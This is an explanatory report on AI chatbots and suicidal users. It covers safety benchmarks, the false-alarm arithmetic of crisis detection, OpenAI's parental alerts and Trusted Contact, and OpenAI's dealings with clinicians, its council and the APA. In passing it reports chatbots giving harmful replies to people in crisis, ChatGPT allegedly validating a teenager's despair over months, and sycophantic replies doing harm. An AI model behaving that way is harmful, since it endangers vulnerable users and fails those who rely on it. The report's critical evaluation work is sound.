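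Another test, *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), measured the quality of the help models offered. Clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations and specified what a good reply to each should contain. The best of 25 models met 88.4% of the weighted criteria and the median model 71.4%. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognized the crisis, it still missed at least one step toward getting help. But in a sample of 200 such conversations, 94.5% offered some route to a human being, and the usual fault was generic or incomplete guidance. One model, however, returned nothing at all, not even a phone number, in 7.5% of conversations.

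The scoring also favored longer replies. The top-ranked model's typical reply was 747 words long, more than twice the norm, and the model fell to seventh place when the researchers adjusted for length. Someone in the narrowed state of mind that Whiteside describes may not read a reply that long.

The best-known benchmark, VERA-MH, uses an AI model to play the suicidal user. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 invented users with different levels of risk and openness. A second AI model judges whether the chatbot noticed the danger, asked about it, guided the user to human care, was supportive and kept to its limits as an AI. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues had six clinicians rate 90 conversations from an earlier version with only ten invented users. The clinicians agreed with one another fairly well (0.77, where 1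 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and the AI judge agreed with their consensus slightly better (0.81). In just over half of their ratings, the clinicians faulted the chatbot for failing to ask whether the user was suicidal or unsafe. When clinicians disagreed, it was most often over whether a response was best practice or had high potential for harm.

Spring Health, a company that sells mental health care, built the VERA-MH benchmark and employed all six clinicians. The company also scored its own AI product 82 out of 100 and ranked it above general-purpose chatbots. The benchmark's code is public, so outsiders can check it, but a company's high score on its own test is weak evidence that its product is safer.

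Companion chatbots did badly in a test of consumer products, which gives the Jed Foundation's proposed ban some support. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) had an AI model play six suicidal characters, including two teenagers, in 960 conversations. Companion apps averaged 15.1 harmful behaviors per conversation, compared with 5.0 for general-purpose chatbots. However, the general-purpose chatbot Grok 4.3 averaged 12.0, so a ban on companions would not cover every dangerous product. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 were the safest, at 2.1 and 1.4. An OpenAI model judged the conversations, and outside experts reviewed its definitions but not its verdicts, so the gap between companions and the safest chatbots is more reliable than the exact scores.

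Tests with scripts and invented users leave out much of what happens in real conversations. Nepal and colleagues' simulated user had no age or history and refused in the same words every time, whereas a real person might explain, relent or come back the next night. Most of these tests also query the model directly, without the banners and alerts that a consumer app may add. Chatbots handle indirect signs of danger less well than plain statements, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), which reported on a test built on 300 clinician-designed role plays. Simulations also cannot show whether a reply led anyone to call a crisis line or kept them alive.

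### Why most alarms would be false

Before a company can alert a relative or the police, its software has to detect that someone is in danger. Few users are in danger at any one time, so even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that 1,500 of every million users show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, which is close to OpenAI's estimate. Suppose also that a detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

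| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of suicidal planning | 1,425 | 75 | 1,500 |
| No such signs | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |
| Total | 11,410 | 988,590 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,425 of the 11,410 alarms are correct, or about one in eight. False alarms outnumber correct ones because 1% of a very large group is more people than 95% of a very small one.

Human reviewers can improve these odds. If they dismissed nine in ten false alarms and confirmed nine in ten real ones, a little over half of the remaining alerts would be right. But the system would miss nearly 220 people in danger instead of 75. The reviewers would also have to read more than a million alarms for every 100 million users.

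Whether it is good enough for one alarm in eight to be real depends on the response. With seven false alarms for each real one, acting on all of them makes sense only if it helps the person in danger more than seven times as much as it harms each person wrongly flagged. A message with a crisis-line number easily meets that standard, since a novelist researching a scene can ignore it. A call to a parent is harder to justify, because it reveals something private and could endanger a teenager whose home is unsafe. Sending the police to eight homes to reach one person in danger would be very hard to defend, and fear of such visits might stop other people from confiding in a chatbot.

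Even when an alarm is correct, the person might not have died without it. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention center, as saying that three or four of every hundred people at high risk die by suicide over the next couple of years. That is a reason to prefer help that would also benefit the other 96 or 97.

### Parental alerts and Trusted Contact

AI companies have mostly kept to the least intrusive response. When Saltz and Leibowicz reviewed public policies in February 2026, Anthropic's software showed a crisis banner when it detected suicide or self-harm content, and ChatGPT offered hotlines and grounding exercises. They knew of no company that sent self-harm cases to the police or directly to human support. OpenAI had said it didn't involve the police because of users' privacy. But according to Freedenthal, Altman had said that ChatGPT would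 notify parents or the authorities when a minor revealed suicidal thoughts.

OpenAI now alerts parents who have linked their account to their teenager's if it detects signs of acute distress. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a similar option for adults, introduced in May 2026. An adult user can nominate another adult, who must accept the role. If the software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then examines the case. If they agree that the danger may be serious, OpenAI sends the contact a short message, without extracts from the chat, to tell them that self-harm came up and encourage them to check in.

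This design deals sensibly with several of the problems above. The user chooses the contact in advance and gets a warning first, so the alert is much less coercive than a police visit. The reviewers screen out some false alarms, and a mistaken message to a friend usually does limited harm. It still falls short of a warm handoff, because nobody joins the conversation and the friend may not see the message for hours. OpenAI aims to finish each review within an hour, but Whiteside would be trying to get the user through the next ten minutes. The feature is also optional, so it doesn't help people who never turn it on, who may include those with nobody to nominate.

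Adam Raine would have been too young for Trusted Contact. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's software was already flagging his messages. If so, a parental alert could have reached his family, but only if they had linked their accounts to his.

OpenAI did not say in its announcement how many alerts it expected to send, how many would be mistaken, or whether a similar alert had ever helped anyone. Nepal and colleagues report that older programs to encourage help-seeking have improved people's attitudes but, on average, not their behavior. The Jed Foundation wants companies to publish how often users reach 988 or complete a safety plan. SB 243's annual reports will instead count referrals, which can increase even if no more people call.

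## The clinicians OpenAI recruited and what its data show

OpenAI developed its parental alerts and Trusted Contact with advice from clinicians and researchers. It consults a large pool of physicians, a small council of academics and, more recently, the APA, and it employs at least one mental health specialist in a senior post. None of them can overrule the company. *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), which introduced the council, states, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make." The best evidence of their influence is therefore what OpenAI did after hearing from them.

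### The network and the council

The largest group is the Global Physician Network, whose size OpenAI has described inconsistently. In May 2025 the company released HealthBench, a test of how well AI models handle health conversations. It built the test with 262 physicians practicing in 60 countries, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). That October it said the network had nearly 300 physicians and psychologists, more than 170 of whom had worked on mental health. In May 2026 OpenAI counted "more than 260 licensed physicians" in the network and mentioned the 170 mental health experts separately. Three months later, in *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026), it referred to "more than 260 mental health experts."

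The last description is probably a mistake, since the figure of 260 matches the number of physicians. About 170 people, including some primary care practitioners, have worked on mental health. They write ideal answers to difficult prompts, analyze and rate ChatGPT's replies, and give general guidance.

The Expert Council deals with broader questions, such as what a healthy relationship with an AI looks like. OpenAI announced it on October 14, 2025, seven weeks after the Raines sued, although it had consulted many of the members informally earlier that year. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* described eight founding members:

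| Member | Affiliation at the time | Field |
|---|---|---|
| David Bickham | Boston Children's Hospital and Harvard | Social media and young people's mental health |
| Mathilde Cerioli | everyone.AI, a nonprofit | AI and child development |
| Munmun De Choudhury | Georgia Tech | Online technology and mental health |
| Tracy Dennis-Tiwary | Hunter College | Psychology and digital games for mental health |
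| Sara Johansen | Stanford | Digital mental health care |
| David Mohr | Northwestern | Technology to prevent and treat depression and anxiety |
| Andrew Przybylski | Oxford | Human behavior and technology |
| Robert Ross | Formerly the California Endowment | Pediatrics and public health |

By June 2026 OpenAI's page listed only six people, without Johansen and Przybylski. Johansen had evidently joined the company, which in August quoted Johansen as its head of mental health and well-being product policy. OpenAI gave no reason for Przybylski's departure.

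None of the council's eight members was a suicide-prevention specialist, and one news report put this in its headline: *OpenAI unveils "wellness" council; suicide prevention expert not included*. Clinicians from OpenAI's physician network advise it on crisis intervention, but the company had also asked council members a suicide-prevention question, which was how to tell parents that their teenager seemed to be in distress.

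The council's members also differ in how wary they are of chatbots. De Choudhury said in the same report that for people without human connection, a bond with a machine "can be better than not having any connection at all." This view is closer to Freedenthal's than to the Jed Foundation's.

### What OpenAI measured in October 2025

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published on October 27, 2025, estimates that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That is about 1.2 million people a week, based on the figure of more than 800 million weekly users in Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*. OpenAI also estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania and that 0.15% seem unusually attached to ChatGPT. Some people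 fall into more than one of these groups.

The company warned that these numbers could change significantly. Suicidal conversations are rare, so a small change in the definition or the detection software can change the total substantially. The estimate also includes some false alarms and misses people who never mention their suicidal thoughts. OpenAI did not give a separate figure for teenagers in the post. The estimate also doesn't show whether ChatGPT made anyone suicidal, since many of these users may have been in crisis before they opened it.

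Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 ChatGPT replies to serious mental health conversations. They compared the updated GPT-5 with earlier models and judged whether each reply was desirable. Among 630 replies about suicide and self-harm, they found 52% fewer undesirable answers from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine had used. The reduction was 39% for psychosis and similar conditions and 42% for emotional reliance.

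The clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable to the 0.77 in the VERA-MH study, because the VERA-MH scale already discounts agreement by chance. Two people who tossed coins to choose between "desirable" and "undesirable" would agree half the time, so the agreement among OpenAI's clinicians was only about 42% to 54% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Because they differed on roughly one reply in four, they could not give OpenAI a single correct answer to train toward.

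OpenAI also claimed two improvements over the August 2025 version of GPT-5. On a test of more than 1,000 conversations about suicide and self-harm, which OpenAI chose for their difficulty, the share of acceptable replies rose from 77% to 91%. About one reply in eleven still failed, though the company says this rate does not represent ordinary use. It also estimated that faulty replies in live conversations on the same subject fell by 65%, but it gave no starting rate.

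OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says that language models scored tests of this kind. The models checked whether a reply broke the company's policies, which is a lower standard than good care. A reply could pass and still omit a step that a crisis counselor would consider essential.

The company also reported more than 95% reliability in long conversations, where it had admitted weakness on the day the Raines sued. The charted results came from conversations in which users asked for self-harm instructions. Refusing such a request at the end of a long conversation is an improvement. But the Raines also allege that ChatGPT validated their son's despair over several months, which a test of refusals would not detect.

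### Grading its own product

OpenAI is in some ways best placed to investigate, because outsiders cannot see its live traffic. A higher score on an unchanged test is also useful evidence that a model has changed. But the company defined a good reply, selected the difficult cases and recruited the clinicians. Some members of the network wrote ideal answers and some rated replies, but OpenAI did not say in the post whether the same people did both. If they did, they may have been checking how well ChatGPT had learned their own preferences. OpenAI also did not say whether the raters knew which model had produced each reply, or what happened to any user afterward.

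In its system card for the next version, GPT-5.1, OpenAI reported that the default model's mental health score had fallen from 94.4% to 88.3% and its emotional reliance score from 98.6% to 94.5%, while both self-harm scores had risen slightly. The company deserves credit for publishing the declines. It also cautioned that its early measurements on live traffic have "wide error bars" because bad replies are rare and the trials are small. A modest decline in safety could therefore reach users before OpenAI was sure of it.

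OpenAI has continued to include mental health in its safety tests, including those for the models covered in *GPT-5.6 August Updates*. In September 2026, *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presented an open benchmark that OpenAI developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. The benchmark goes beyond emergencies to cover everyday troubles, such as a difficult relationship, where a sycophantic reply can do harm even when no one is in obvious danger. Because the benchmark is open, other researchers can run it and dispute the grading.

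The best outside check so far broadly supports OpenAI's claim of progress. In August 2026 Transluce, a research organization, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of AI models from several companies. The newer models responded much better when the crisis was obvious, but they still sometimes struggled when the danger was less clear, for example when a user brought up suicide through role-play or creative writing. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymized information about how people use their chatbots, which made the simulations more realistic, but the test did not include real users.

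A chatbot can be unsafe even after its model improves, and alerts that clinicians helped design can fail to send. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, which includes quiet hours and notifies parents about high-risk conversations, according to SmarterArticles' *The Experiment Already Running* (2026). Common Sense Media tested it, found failures in five key areas, and called it an unacceptable risk, Bonifacic reported in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (2026). Some guardrails did not work as OpenAI had described, Harrison Dupré wrote in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (2026).

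### When the council said no

The advisers' clearest successes are small. OpenAI consulted individual council members about which parental controls to build first and how to notify parents, and says their feedback made the alerts sound more caring and respectful. The wording matters because a frightened parent may be about to confront a teenager. But OpenAI had already decided to build the controls, so following the advice required little change to its plans.

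The planned "adult mode" tested the council's influence on a decision OpenAI might not want to change. In October 2025, hours after the company introduced the council, Altman said that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults. After people criticized the plan, he replied that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*).

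In January 2026 the council unanimously opposed the plan, The Wall Street Journal reported in March. Members objected that users could become unhealthily dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find a way in, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. One member pointed to users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with the chatbot. OpenAI had already told the council that it intended to go ahead. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reported that the council had eight members, so Johansen may have been among those who objected.

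The worry about minors was justified. The Journal found that OpenAI's age-prediction software at one point mistook about 12% of minors for adults. Around 100 million under-18s use ChatGPT each week, so that could mean 12 million teenagers. OpenAI said its software meets industry standards and no such system is foolproof. Such errors also weaken OpenAI's suicide protections, because the company uses age prediction to decide who gets the teenage version of ChatGPT.

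OpenAI postponed adult mode in early March, saying it had higher priorities. Later that month, the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved it indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributed the decision to all three groups. heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* said that investors' criticism and internal resistance were decisive and that the feature promised little for OpenAI's business. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reported that the company now wanted long-term research first. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that in September 2026 adult mode still had no launch date and the restrictions on erotic content remained in force.

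The council got the result it wanted, at least for now. But in January OpenAI was ready to proceed against the council's unanimous advice, and it backed down only after investors and employees objected and the age-prediction problem came to light. The council probably strengthened the case against adult mode but could not have won it alone.

### The APA as critic and partner

The APA has more to lose than an individual adviser because it also lobbies for rules that would bind OpenAI. In a November 2025 advisory, it criticized ChatGPT by name for lacking evidence and expert input. By May 2026 the APA was helping OpenAI with Trusted Contact, and Evans, the APA's chief executive, gave a supportive quote for the launch announcement.

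OpenAI announced the wider collaboration on August 6, 2026. Earlier that year, it and the APA had brought together clinicians, researchers, educators and young people to discuss where teenagers lack support. The two organizations now plan to produce guides for parents, and resources to help clinicians and school psychologists recognize when a young person relies too heavily on AI. They also plan to study how AI should respond to young people in distress and adapt to their stage of development. The announcement describes no joint decision-making body, so the APA's role appears to be advisory.

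A good argument for taking part is that federal legislation is slow, while a psychologist who persuades a product team can change what millions of teenagers see within weeks. Evans said the purpose was to make sure the APA's knowledge "reaches the people building these systems." That addresses the advisory's criticism that expert input was lacking.

The APA may find it harder to condemn safeguards it helped design. OpenAI also benefits immediately from its association with the country's main psychological organization, while most of their joint work is still only planned. OpenAI disclosed no funding terms in its announcement, so parents and regulators cannot tell whether it pays the APA or whether the APA is free to publish findings that embarrass the company.

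A month later, *Understanding "AI psychosis"* (2026), in the APA's magazine, still reported on psychologists who were pushing for safeguards. That is mildly reassuring, although the magazine may have commissioned the article before the announcement. The APA would show its independence more clearly by continuing to press Congress for outside testing before release and limits on features that prolong use. Those measures would cost OpenAI far more than a guide for parents.

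OpenAI's research grants raise the same problem. In September 2026 it invited applications for $5 million in grants to study how generative AI affects people aged 13 to 17, with up to $1 million per project. SmarterArticles reported that reviewers were to consider whether a project could produce trustworthy findings, favorable to AI companies or not. The criterion is sensible and the field badly needs money, but researchers who hope for a second grant have a reason to soften their criticism of OpenAI.

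In November, OpenAI pledged another $2 million to an international research network, in *Supporting research on AI and children's safety*. A shared network may make the results more independent of OpenAI. But money alone would not give researchers access to the companies' data, which Prinstein also asked Congress for.
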